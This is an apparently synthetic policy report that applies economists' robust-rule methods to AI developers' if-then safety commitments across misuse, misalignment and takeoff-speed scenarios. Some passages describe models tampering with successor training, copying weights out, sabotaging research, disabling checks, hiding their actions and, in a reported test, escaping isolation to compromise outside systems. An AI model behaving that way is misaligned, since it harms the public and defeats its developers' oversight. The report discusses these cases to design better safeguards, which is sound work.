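# Designing if-then AI safety commitments that hold up under rival views of the danger

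## What are if-then safety commitments, and why test them against rival views of the danger?

An if-then safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to take a stated action if an AI system meets a stated condition, usually a dangerous capability. The action may be a safeguard, a restriction on who can use the system, a delay or a halt. Developers publish these promises, along with their decision procedures, in frontier safety frameworks, which cover severe risks from the most capable ("frontier") models.

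Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one such commitment, on chemical and biological weapons. It applies if an AI system can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, one of these weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such systems, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promises to maintain or improve on a set of protections it calls ASL-3.

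### The parts of a commitment

The promise rests on a threat model, an account of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. Holden Karnofsky set out the threat model for this case in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Some chemical and biological weapons need only a modest budget and no materials that are hard to get, but few people have the necessary expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way. A human expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. An AI model as good as that expert would then be able to coach any determined user. Each step in this account is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Karnofsky mentions efforts under way to test whether remote coaching works, and adds that tight controls on DNA synthesis could make the weapons infeasible even for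 someone with excellent advice.

The "if" part of the commitment, its trigger, consists of a condition and the measurement that shows whether a model meets it. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is open to a wide range of interpretations. In Karnofsky's more precise, illustrative version, a model meets the condition if its advice gives the person seeking help a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. That person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise.

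Measuring this is hard because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have novices try to build and release a real weapon with and without the model's help. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Testers can have volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI model over a chat service, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the far harder job of coaching someone through a weapons project. A good score proves much less, because answering questions is easier than coaching. A developer that acts on a good score therefore acts early, which leaves a safety margin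 between the capability level that triggers the response and the level judged dangerous.

Such tests can underestimate a model when testers fail to draw out an ability it has, or overestimate it when it has only memorized similar problems. Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance, writing that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This lets the company use better tests as they appear, but outsiders cannot work out beforehand which result would trigger the response.

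The response is the "then" part. ASL-3 includes automated filters for dangerous requests, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, and a continual search for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules. It also includes security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who holds a copy can undo the training that makes the model refuse. In Karnofsky's stricter example, a developer that cannot put adequate protections in place should not release the model or even store it until it can, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Anthropic's policy included a similar pause commitment until the company dropped it in February 2026, Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

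Somebody has to decide whether the condition holds and whether the response is adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and a separate oversight trust. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose much of the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At both companies, the people who judge whether a costly response is due also run the business that would pay for it.

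### From the first policies to twelve frameworks

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits with first proposing "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, after developing it with METR, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk under the threshold.

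Karnofsky's paper followed in September 2024 and gave the practice its general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. He credits the name "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. Karnofsky had a stake in the practice, since he had worked with METR on the original idea and later led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy.

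By early 2026 twelve companies had frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve that published or updated one during 2025, and Williams and Freund also count twelve, including Anthropic. Some signatories of the Seoul commitments were slow to publish theirs. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from early 2025, lists six that had not yet done so, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The frameworks have also acquired some legal weight. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, which makes it more important to know what the frameworks commit companies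 to do.

Published frameworks often lack some of these parts. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many frameworks name a capability without explicitly linking it to the real-world harm it might lead to, which leaves readers to guess the threat model.

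### Two disagreements that the form does not settle

Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments is that people can act together on them even if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon can sign because the safeguards will soon apply, and those who expect it late or never can sign because they will have to do little more than run tests. The argument works for disagreements about timing because the capability itself triggers the safeguards, so nobody has to agree on a date.

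But a developer still has to choose which capability to watch for, when to check for it and how long the response may take, and those choices depend on two other questions that experts dispute.

One disagreement is over whether the main danger is misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with the help of an AI system, as when a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software and then breaks in. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers did not intend, as when a model helping to train its successor secretly tampers with the training. Bengio and colleagues likewise separate malicious use from malfunctions, and count loss of control over AI as a malfunction.

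Anthropic sets different triggers for weapons and misalignment. The weapons threshold concerns what a user could get out of the model. The misalignment threshold concerns how heavily people rely on the model, how much access it has to sensitive assets, and whether it has a moderate capacity for independent action and "subterfuge", none of which a chemistry exam would measure. The responses also differ. For weapons, the company promises to keep specific protections running, while for misalignment its own plan is mainly to publish reports describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the level of risk.

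The other dispute is over takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Suppose that a developer needs a year to build security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights, and promises to begin when the trigger fires. If it keeps that promise, it will finish years before the end of a decade-long takeoff, but six months after the end of a six-month one. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

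Anthropic's threshold for this kind of acceleration is a doubling of the rate of progress, if research done by AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, so the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9) and a safety margin that would have lasted a year lasts six months.

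### A test that comes too late

A commitment that works against one danger can fail against another. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks before public release, and to hold back any model that has this ability until safeguards are ready. This works well against criminal customers, who cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. But it does nothing if the danger is a model that acts against its developer's intentions while staff are training it or using it inside the company, because that harm comes before the test. A more accurate test or a lower threshold would not help, because the test would still come too late.

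METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a powerful model just before release can come too late, because the model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. An AI agent might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Testing before release is normal for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk falls on the consumer, and METR grants that it would suit AI as well if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. But such testing also misses some misuse, since thieves could steal the weights before release and employees could misuse the model in secret, so the split between misuse and misalignment is not perfectly clean.

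OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, with safeguards deliberately reduced, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model. The harm happened during testing, before a rule about release would have applied.

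METR still calls tests before release likely necessary. It also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, and secure and monitor models that the public never sees. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already went partway toward this. It required safeguards before release for models at the "High" threshold, and also during development for models at the more severe "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company planned to release them.

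A developer also can't avoid the choice by applying the strictest rule at every stage. Repeated tests and restrictions during training take time and money and hold back useful research. If the real danger is criminal customers and progress is slow, much of that effort adds very little safety. A developer who prepares only for fast misalignment could spend years on these measures and might face growing pressure to abandon the whole commitment.

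### Looking for rules that do acceptably under every view

If-then commitments therefore need triggers and responses that work acceptably whichever view is right. We can test them in four scenarios: slow misuse, fast misuse, slow misalignment and fast misalignment. A rule that works acceptably in all four might not be the best in any of them. Such a rule could include the safeguards that Karnofsky says many threat models have in common, above all strong security for model weights. He thinks these would probably also help against risks nobody has thought of yet. This is plausible, but it is an intuition, and he does not work out how much a developer would lose by relying on it if a particular view of the danger turned out to be correct.

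Monetary economists work out losses of this kind by running one rule for setting interest rates through several rival models of the economy. A brief search turned up no published study that does the full equivalent for AI safety commitments, though two works come close. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends stress-testing policies across hundreds of plausible futures instead of relying on contested forecasts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares fixed rules by their worst shortfall from the best available choice. However, it varies how well safety research works while keeping the underlying hazard the same, so it doesn't treat misuse and misalignment as rival accounts of the danger.

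The economists' results on monetary policy are established research, but this report's application of them to AI commitments is new. We often have to use rough judgments where the economists had models fitted to decades of data, so our conclusions about particular triggers and responses deserve less confidence.

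## How do economists test a policy rule when they disagree about the economy?

Central banks such as the US Federal Reserve try to keep inflation low and steady mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less, and inflation falls after a delay. An interest-rate rule is a formula that sets this rate from a few economic measurements. The best-known one, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, raises the rate when inflation rises above its target or the economy produces more than it can sustain.

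An interest-rate rule resembles an if-then commitment because both settle in advance how someone will respond to a measurement, but the rule is a weaker promise. As Rudebusch and Svensson (1999) point out in *Policy Rules for Inflation Targeting*, no central bank follows such a formula mechanically, and at best it gives policymakers a baseline to compare with what they actually do. Economists can still estimate what would happen if a bank did follow the rule, but their estimates vary widely depending on which model of the economy they use.

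Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, looked for a single rule that would do acceptably in three such models. They chose the models, wrote down a loss (a single number for how bad an outcome is), found the best policy in each model, ran every rule in every model, and compared the results. Their rule is

i = ρ·i₋₁ + (1 − ρ)·π + α·π + β·y

Here i is this quarter's interest rate, i₋₁ is last quarter's rate, and π is average inflation over the past four quarters. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy's output is above the level it can sustain, and it is negative when output is below that level. The bank chooses ρ, α and β. A high ρ keeps this quarter's rate close to last quarter's, α sets the extra response to inflation, and β sets the response to the output gap.

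With ρ = 0.6, α = 0.8 and β = 1.1, the bank eventually responds strongly, but over several quarters, if inflation goes one point above normal and stays there with no output gap. It raises the rate to 1.2 points above normal in the first quarter (0.4 + 0.8) and 1.9 points above normal in the second (0.6 × 1.2 + 1.2). The rate then gradually approaches 3 points above normal.

### Three models that disagree about expectations

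The economists' dispute is largely about whether people look ahead. In the forward-looking model, known as the New Keynesian benchmark, inflation this quarter equals 0.99 times the inflation people expect for next quarter, plus 0.096 times the output gap, plus a random shock. People in this model know the central bank's rule and use it to forecast. If they expect high interest rates next year, they spend less today, so the bank can affect the economy now by promising future rates.

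In Rudebusch and Svensson's backward-looking model, inflation depends on inflation in the previous four quarters, with weights that add up to one, plus 0.14 times last quarter's output gap. A burst of inflation therefore persists until the central bank pushes output below its sustainable level. Promises about future interest rates have no effect, and a change in the rate has its largest effect only after several years. They defended this choice partly by noting that central banks used models with a similar structure and that many policymakers seemed more comfortable with them.

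A third model, by the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer, falls between the other two. In it, people look ahead, but their spending habits and the contracts that set wages and prices make output and inflation slow to change.

These are reference models, rival descriptions of the American economy that economists use to test a rule. Each is plausible, and its builders chose its numbers to match features of American data, so a central banker could not easily dismiss it.

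### Putting a number on a bad outcome

Levin and Williams measured the loss in each model as

L = Var(inflation) + λ·Var(output gap) + φ·Var(change in interest rate)

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so one large swing counts for more than several small ones. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much the policymaker minds swings in output compared with swings in inflation, and φ (phi) does the same for abrupt changes in the interest rate. A policymaker with λ = 0 does not care about output, and Mervyn King, later governor of the Bank of England, called such a person an "inflation nutter".

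Economists don't agree on these weights either. The value of λ derived from theory is about 0.01 under one assumption about how firms and workers renew their contracts and about 1 under another. Levin and Williams therefore repeated the exercise for all twelve combinations of λ (0, 0.5, 1 or 2) and φ (0.1, 0.5 or 1).

They then worked out the best policy for each model, without limiting it to three numbers, and its loss. A rule's relative loss in a model is the percentage by which its loss exceeds that of the best policy for that model. Suppose λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. In the forward-looking model, the rule with ρ = 0.6 gives a variance of 4.3 for inflation, 4.7 for the output gap and 6.2 for the change in the interest rate. Its loss is 4.3 + 4.7 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 12.1. The best policy for that model has a loss of 9.6, so the rule's relative loss is 26 percent.

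To judge whether 26 percent is a lot, Levin and Williams compared it with US history. With the same weights, the loss Americans experienced in the 1970s, a decade of high and erratic inflation, was about 125 percent higher than in the 1990s. Using this rough yardstick, they suggest that a relative loss of 25 or even 50 percent might count as satisfactory, and that one far above 100 percent would be unacceptable.

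### What happened when they swapped the rules

The table gives relative losses for λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. Each of the first three rules is the best three-number rule for a different model. The last rule has the lowest average loss when all three models get equal weight.

| Rule | ρ | α | β | Forward-looking model | Middle model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forward-looking model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
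| Best for the middle model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Best for the backward-looking model | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Equal weights | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 26% | 15% | 12% |

The rules that suit the forward-looking model made the backward-looking model unstable in all twelve combinations of λ and φ, meaning that swings in inflation and output grew without limit. The unrestricted best policies for the forward-looking model did the same.

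The cause is a value of ρ above one. With ρ at 1.5, a raised interest rate tends to keep rising by itself until inflation or output falls below normal. In the forward-looking model, people foresee this escalation and hold back at once, so the bank rarely has to carry it out. In the backward-looking model, people don't anticipate the increases, and the bank keeps raising the rate during the years it takes to have an effect. It overshoots and then has to correct with an even bigger swing in the other direction.

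The equal-weight rule avoids this. By the yardstick, it does satisfactorily in all three models, though it isn't the best in any of them. The results are slightly better with λ = 0.5, where the loss is at most 15 percent above the best attainable on average and at most 21 percent above it in any one model. With λ at 1 or 2, those figures rise to 24 and 35 percent. A robust rule is one that does acceptably in every model considered, even if it is best in none.

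Levin and Williams credit the economist Patrick Minford with an interpretation of robust rules in which each member of a committee believes a different model. A robust rule is one that every member can accept, even though each would have preferred another. A rule that does terribly in one member's model makes agreement harder. An AI company's board might face a similar problem if one director fears criminal users and another fears the model itself.

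The equal-weight compromise rule performs poorly when the committee cares only about inflation and smooth interest rates (λ = 0). Its average loss is then 57 to 75 percent above the best, and its loss in the forward-looking model is 115 to 173 percent above. So whether a robust rule exists can depend on what people value, even if the models stay the same.

Kuester and Wieland (2008), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, think percentages make this case look worse than it is, because the same increase in loss is a larger percentage when the best attainable loss is small. In Levin and Williams's figures for λ = 0 and φ = 0.5, the equal-weight rule adds 2.4 to the loss in both the forward-looking and the middle model, but that is a rise of 127 percent in one and 61 percent in the other.

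Kuester and Wieland instead express the extra loss as the increase in the standard deviation of inflation (the square root of its variance) that would do the same damage. In four models of the euro area, again with no weight on output, the extra loss from an equal-weight rule was equivalent to an increase of at most 0.16 percentage points. In relative terms, the same result was a 53 percent rise in loss. They used different models of a different economy, so this doesn't overturn the American result, but it is a good reason to look at absolute losses alongside relative ones.

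Levin and Williams also let the rule respond to three more measurements: the interest rate two quarters back, inflation in the latest quarter alone, and last quarter's output gap. This barely helped when λ was above zero. Extra measurements let a designer fit a rule to the quirks of one model, but the three models have different quirks, so a rule that has to work in all of them gains little from the extra measurements. By contrast, dropping last quarter's interest rate from the rule raised the average loss with λ = 1 by about 10 percent for φ = 0.5 and 20 percent for φ = 1.

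Finally, Levin and Williams ran the equal-weight rules in five models they had not used to choose them, which is a fairer test. With λ above zero, the relative losses ranged from 3 to 68 percent. They call this "reasonable (although not stellar)", which seems right, since several losses exceed the 50 percent they had described as satisfactory. With λ = 0, the losses ranged from 26 to 200 percent. All five models include some forward-looking behavior, so they don't cover the full range of the original three.

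### Fault tolerance

Engineers call a system fault-tolerant if it keeps working when a part fails. Levin and Williams borrowed the term for models. A model has high fault tolerance if its loss rises only a little when policy departs from what is best for that model. Economists can check this by changing one number in the rule at a time, holding the others at their best values, and plotting the relative loss; a flatter curve means higher tolerance.

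Levin and Williams illustrate the idea with two models, A and B, and a rule with a single adjustable number. Each model has its own best value for that number, and there are four possibilities:

- Both curves are flat. Even if the best values are far apart, anything between them does well in both models, and a compromise is cheap insurance.
- The curve for A is steep and the curve for B is flat. The designer should then choose a value close to the best one for A, because this costs little if B turns out to be right.
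- Both curves are steep and the best values are far apart. Every compromise does badly in at least one model.
- The curves never cross. Any value that keeps one economy stable makes the other unstable.

A robust rule exists only if the regions of high tolerance overlap, which is possible when at least one of the curves is flat. Two experts can recommend very different policies and still compromise easily if neither expects a moderate departure from their recommendation to cause a disaster. If one of them expects a disaster, the rule should be closer to that expert's recommendation than to the other's, even if their models are equally likely to be right.

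The backward-looking model responds to ρ as A does. With λ = 1, the backward-looking model tolerates values of ρ up to about 0.75, above which performance deteriorates quickly. The forward-looking model tolerates a wide range, so a moderate ρ works in both.

The trouble with λ = 0 is that no single value of β, the response to the output gap, suits all three models. In the backward-looking model the bank can influence inflation only by changing output, so it has to respond strongly to the output gap even if it cares only about inflation. In the other two models the bank also restrains inflation through people's expectations. There, responding to the output gap steadies output, which this policymaker doesn't value, and makes inflation and interest rates less steady. With φ = 0.5, the best β is 0.9 in the backward-looking model and roughly zero in the other two.

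This check changes one number at a time, so it could miss interactions between two numbers. Levin and Williams use it to understand a result, but they still search for the best rule directly.

### Four models that were too much alike

An earlier study shows how easily a test of this kind can mislead. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested rules in four models of the American economy. They favored rules with ρ equal to one, in which the bank decides how much to change the interest rate from its last setting. A rule of this type that suited one model did almost as well as possible in each of the other three. More complicated rules could do slightly better in one model but typically did poorly in the others.

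But all four models assumed rational expectations, meaning that people know how the economy works and make the best forecasts they can. The economist Thomas Sargent suggested that the reassuring result might mainly reflect how similar the models were. According to Levin and Williams, Rudebusch and Svensson then found that rules with ρ at one or above typically made their backward-looking model unstable. The rule could handle the differences among the four models, but it depended on their shared assumption of rational expectations.

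Safety commitments could have the same problem. A developer might test a commitment against a lone criminal, an organized gang and a hostile government, find that it works against all of them, and call it robust. But all of those tests assume that a person decides to do harm, so they don't show whether the commitment would work if a model acted against its developer's intentions.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Dueck and Verona searched for robust rules across 29 models of the United States and nine of the euro area, far more than Levin and Williams used. They found that a robust rule responds less to inflation and output growth than the average of the rules that suit the individual models, so a designer can't find a robust rule just by averaging those rules. But these models have common origins and the same basic method, so they may cover less of the real disagreement than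 three models of different kinds.

Another tradition, robust control, begins with a single model. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) develops a theory for policymakers who know that their model is only an approximation. They look for a policy that still works if the truth is close to the model, and usually guard against the worst case within that range. The method handles small errors well, but it can fail if the truth lies outside the range. Marc Giannoni applied it to the forward-looking model and concluded that caution about the model's uncertain parameters called for an even higher ρ. Levin and Williams point out that such rules always make the backward-looking model unstable.

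In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims makes a similar complaint about the early work on robust control of monetary policy. He argues that it examined uncertainty about the exact size of a model's coefficients but made assumptions about much bigger unknowns, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and how easily an economy could slip into a deflationary spiral. He thinks economists hesitate to put probabilities on publicly disputed questions and tend to assert their own side's view instead.

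### Three ways to choose a rule

Once economists know the loss from every rule in every model, they still need a way to pick one. Write Lₘ(r) for the loss from rule r in model m, pₘ for the probability that model m is right, and Lₘ* for the lowest loss that any policy can achieve in model m. There are three common criteria:

- The average-loss criterion, also called the Bayesian approach, picks the rule that minimizes Σ pₘ·Lₘ(r), the probability-weighted sum of the losses.
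- Minimax picks the rule that minimizes maxₘ Lₘ(r), the largest loss in any model.
- Minimax regret picks the rule that minimizes maxₘ [Lₘ(r) − Lₘ*], the largest shortfall from the best available choice in any model.

Minimax and minimax regret need no probabilities, so they appeal to people who can't agree on any. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, describes this as economists' main argument for worst-case methods and adds that such methods don't always lead to more aggressive policy. One can also measure regret in percent, as the largest relative loss.

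The next table applies the three criteria to the same rules as before, plus the rule that minimax selects. It uses the losses that Levin and Williams report for λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. They did not calculate regret, but it follows from their figures by subtraction.

| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forward-looking model | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
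| Best for the middle model | 36.9 | 77.3 | 66.0 |
| Best for the backward-looking model | 17.2 | 25.8 | 6.3 |
| Equal weights | 15.8 | 22.5 | 3.0 |
| Minimax | 18.4 | 21.5 | 10.2 |

Minimax lowers the largest loss from 22.5 to 21.5, but it raises the loss in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. This poor tradeoff arises because the middle model's loss is high whatever the bank does, at 19.5 even under the best policy for that model. Minimax therefore sets policy to reduce that loss and gives no weight to losses in the other models until they are equally large.

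Minimax regret avoids this problem by subtracting the part of the loss that no policy could prevent. Of these five rules, the equal-weight rule has the smallest maximum shortfall, though a search through all possible rules might find a better one. The difference between minimax and minimax regret matters for AI because one scenario could be very bad under every commitment a company might make. Minimax would then choose the commitment almost entirely for that scenario, even if the choice mattered little there and a great deal in the others.

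### Three objections to minimax, and a mixture

Kuester and Wieland examined minimax in detail for the European Central Bank, which had to set policy for the new euro area in 1999 with hardly any data on how that economy worked. They used four models from the bank's research. At first minimax seemed to protect against the worst case without raising the average loss much. Compared with an equal-weight rule, it lowered the worst loss by about 7 percent and raised the average loss by 6 to 17 percent. They then raised three objections to minimax.

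One objection to minimax is that it amounts to an extreme belief. For any minimax rule, some set of probabilities would lead a person who minimizes average loss to choose the same rule. Sims had argued that these implied probabilities are often unreasonable, and that minimax is useful mainly as a shortcut whose implied beliefs people should inspect. Kuester and Wieland calculated the probabilities implied by their minimax rule. Depending on λ, the rule made sense only for someone 96 to 100 percent sure of one of the four models, the one with the highest losses to begin with.

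They also found that minimax rules can be fragile. A central bank never follows a rule exactly, so they asked what would happen if one of the numbers in the rule were slightly off. The equal-weight rule still worked in all four models after small errors. The minimax rule was close to the limit of what the most backward-looking model could tolerate, so a slightly higher ρ led to much larger losses there. Levin and Williams's results show the same fragility. Rounded to one decimal place, their minimax rule and the best rule for the middle model are identical, with ρ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, but in the backward-looking model one has a loss of 21.5 and the other 77.3.

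Their remaining objection is that evidence against a model doesn't change the minimax rule as long as the model stays on the list. Kuester and Wieland gave each model a probability of 25 percent at the start of 1999 and updated these probabilities with data up to the end of 2005. One model rose to about 70 percent and the others fell to about 10 percent each. The minimax rule stayed the same, even though the model that had determined it was among those that fell.

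As a compromise they propose choosing the rule that minimizes

(1 − e)·Σ pₘ·Lₘ(r) + e·maxₘ Lₘ(r)

The number e, between 0 and 1, measures how much insurance the policymaker wants. The formula gives the average-loss criterion when e is 0 and minimax when e is 1. With e = 0.5 and equal probabilities, the worst model gets an effective weight of 62.5 percent and each of the others gets 12.5 percent. The resulting rule was considerably more tolerant of small errors than the minimax rule. New evidence can also change the rule by changing the probabilities, although the rule changed little as the euro-area data came in.

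The mixture is sensible, but it still requires judgment. Somebody has to choose e, and the probabilities still matter. When Kuester and Wieland put nearly all the probability on the most forward-looking model, the mixture lost its tolerance for errors. It can also have part of minimax's weakness, because it still gives the extra weight to the model with the highest unavoidable loss.

### Where the probabilities come from

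Equal weights are a natural choice for someone who has no idea which model is right, but with enough data an economist can do better. Deák, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *All models are wrong but all can be useful*, weighted models by how well they had forecast the economy. They used three models of the United States: one with no problems in the financial system, one in which households limit what they lend to banks, and one in which banks struggle to judge the firms that borrow from them. Starting with data from 1966, they repeatedly estimated each model on the data up to a certain year, used it to forecast the next eight quarters, and scored the forecasts against what happened. They then looked for the weights that gave the mixture of models the best overall score.

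The best mixture gave 63 percent of the weight to the model without financial problems, 37 percent to the one with cautious households, and none to the third. The standard Bayesian method, which weights models by how well they fit past data, gave them 0.6, 99.4 and 0 percent. It tends toward such extremes because it assumes that one of the models is true, so as evidence accumulates, nearly all the weight goes to whichever is least wrong. Deák and colleagues instead think that all three models are false and that each may still be useful at certain times.

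The rule from the mixture held up well, costing at most 0.014 percent of household consumption in any of the three models. If the bank instead used the best rule for the model without financial problems, and the model with cautious households turned out to be right, the cost would be 0.137 percent. Both costs are small, but getting the numbers in a rule slightly wrong could cost up to 5 percent of consumption in the two models with financial problems.

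Weighting models by their average accuracy is worrying when the concern is rare disasters, because it can give no weight to the model that is right about the emergency. The third model's forecasts improved markedly during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when good forecasts mattered most, but its weight stayed at zero because it had done so badly in the calmer decades before. In this case, the mixture's rule happened to work well in that model too. The method isn't yet available for AI anyway, because nobody has fifty years of forecasts about severe misuse or misalignment to score.

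### What the Federal Reserve makes of it

Robust policy is still part of how central bankers think about uncertainty. Williams (2025), who co-wrote the 2003 study and was by then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in his speech *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy* that it is generally possible to find policies that do very well across models, and that robustness sacrifices little performance compared with the protection it brings. He made exceptions for uncertainty about how people form expectations and about quantities that economists measure badly, such as the natural rate of interest. Tolerance can be lower in those cases, so robustness requires a larger sacrifice in performance but is also more worth having. The 2003 study assumed that the central bank measures everything perfectly, and simulations like these typically also assume that the bank keeps to its rule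 and that the public believes it will.

Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) wrote *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* as background for the Federal Reserve's 2025 review of its strategy. They want policy to be systematic enough for people to predict, yet flexible enough to cope with unusual events, and they conclude that no single simple rule gives low losses in every setting. In one of their simulations, inflation starts high and unemployment low. If the economy develops as expected, a rule that changes the interest rate gradually does somewhat better than one that responds at once. If a recession follows, the gradual rule cuts the rate too slowly, and unemployment rises further than under the faster one.

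The obvious remedy is to recalculate the best policy whenever the outlook changes. Garga and colleagues show that this works well in their simulation, where policymakers know which of the two futures will occur. But the resulting policy depends heavily on the chosen model and can be hard to explain to the public. A simple rule, by contrast, may fail in circumstances not covered by the models and shocks its designers used to test it.

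The Federal Reserve's staff prepare several alternative scenarios before each policy meeting and show how the economy might develop in each. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so policymakers who want to weigh the risks have to supply their own.

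## How do fast, slow, misuse and misalignment scenarios differ?

The four reference models for a safety commitment (slow misuse, fast misuse, slow misalignment and fast misalignment) have to be described in words, because nobody has equations for severe AI harm like those the economists used.

Takeoff counts as fast if it lasts about a year or less, and as slow if it lasts five years or more. These cutoffs are arbitrary, but they fit the earlier example of security that takes a year to build, which would be ready in time only in a slow takeoff. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Speed is separate from timing, since a takeoff that begins in 2040 could be over by 2041.

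### The four scenarios

Slow misuse is the scenario closest to ordinary crime. Criminals and hostile governments gain abilities gradually. One year's models write better scam messages, a later year's models find software flaws with little help, and banks, police and software companies adapt in between.

In the fast misuse scenario, anyone with access to a model gets something close to a team of experts within months. A person who could not plan an attack on a power grid in January can plan one in June. The grid's engineers could use the same models to strengthen it, but they need time to test and install repairs.

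In the slow misalignment scenario, companies give models more and more of their work. Occasionally a model does something nobody wanted, such as disabling a check that keeps it from finishing a task. Early cases are clumsy, and staff catch many of them. The danger grows as the models gain access to more systems and get better at hiding what they do.

In a fast misalignment scenario, AI models do most of the research that produces their successors, and they do it faster than people can check it. A flaw in one generation can pass to the next before anyone understands it.

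| Question | Slow misuse | Fast misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | Criminals, hostile governments, company insiders | The same people, with much stronger help | A model pursuing unintended aims | Many copies of a model that does AI research |
| Can it happen before public release? | Only through theft or insiders | Only through theft or insiders, but a stolen model is worth far more | Yes, in training, testing and internal use | Yes, and most likely then |
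| How much warning is there? | Usually years, from smaller crimes | Months or less | Years, if developers look for incidents | Weeks or months, and models may hide the signs |
| Is early harm survivable and instructive? | Usually both | Often survivable, but the lesson may come too late | Usually both, unless a fix removes only the symptom | Possibly neither |
| Which mistake costs most? | Keeping heavy restrictions that add little safety | Releasing a model before safeguards and security are ready | Giving models more access because their tests look clean | Starting to prepare only when the trigger fires |

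These answers are judgments, and each has exceptions. Biological weapons fit the first column badly, because a first serious attack might come without smaller ones before it. Publishing a model's weights is another exception. A company can tighten the rules on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall downloaded copies, so a mistaken release can't be undone even in a slow takeoff.

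### Differences that affect the design

Someone who wants to misuse a model has to reach it through public release, theft or a job at the company, so a developer can concentrate its checks and safeguards on those three routes. Checks against misalignment have to start during training, as the example of the late test showed, and cover what the model is allowed to access as well as what it can do.

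Speed matters mainly because it limits how much a developer can learn along the way. In a slow takeoff, a developer can start with a rough trigger, see which incidents it misses, and improve it. In a fast one, the developer may never get a chance to revise the first version.

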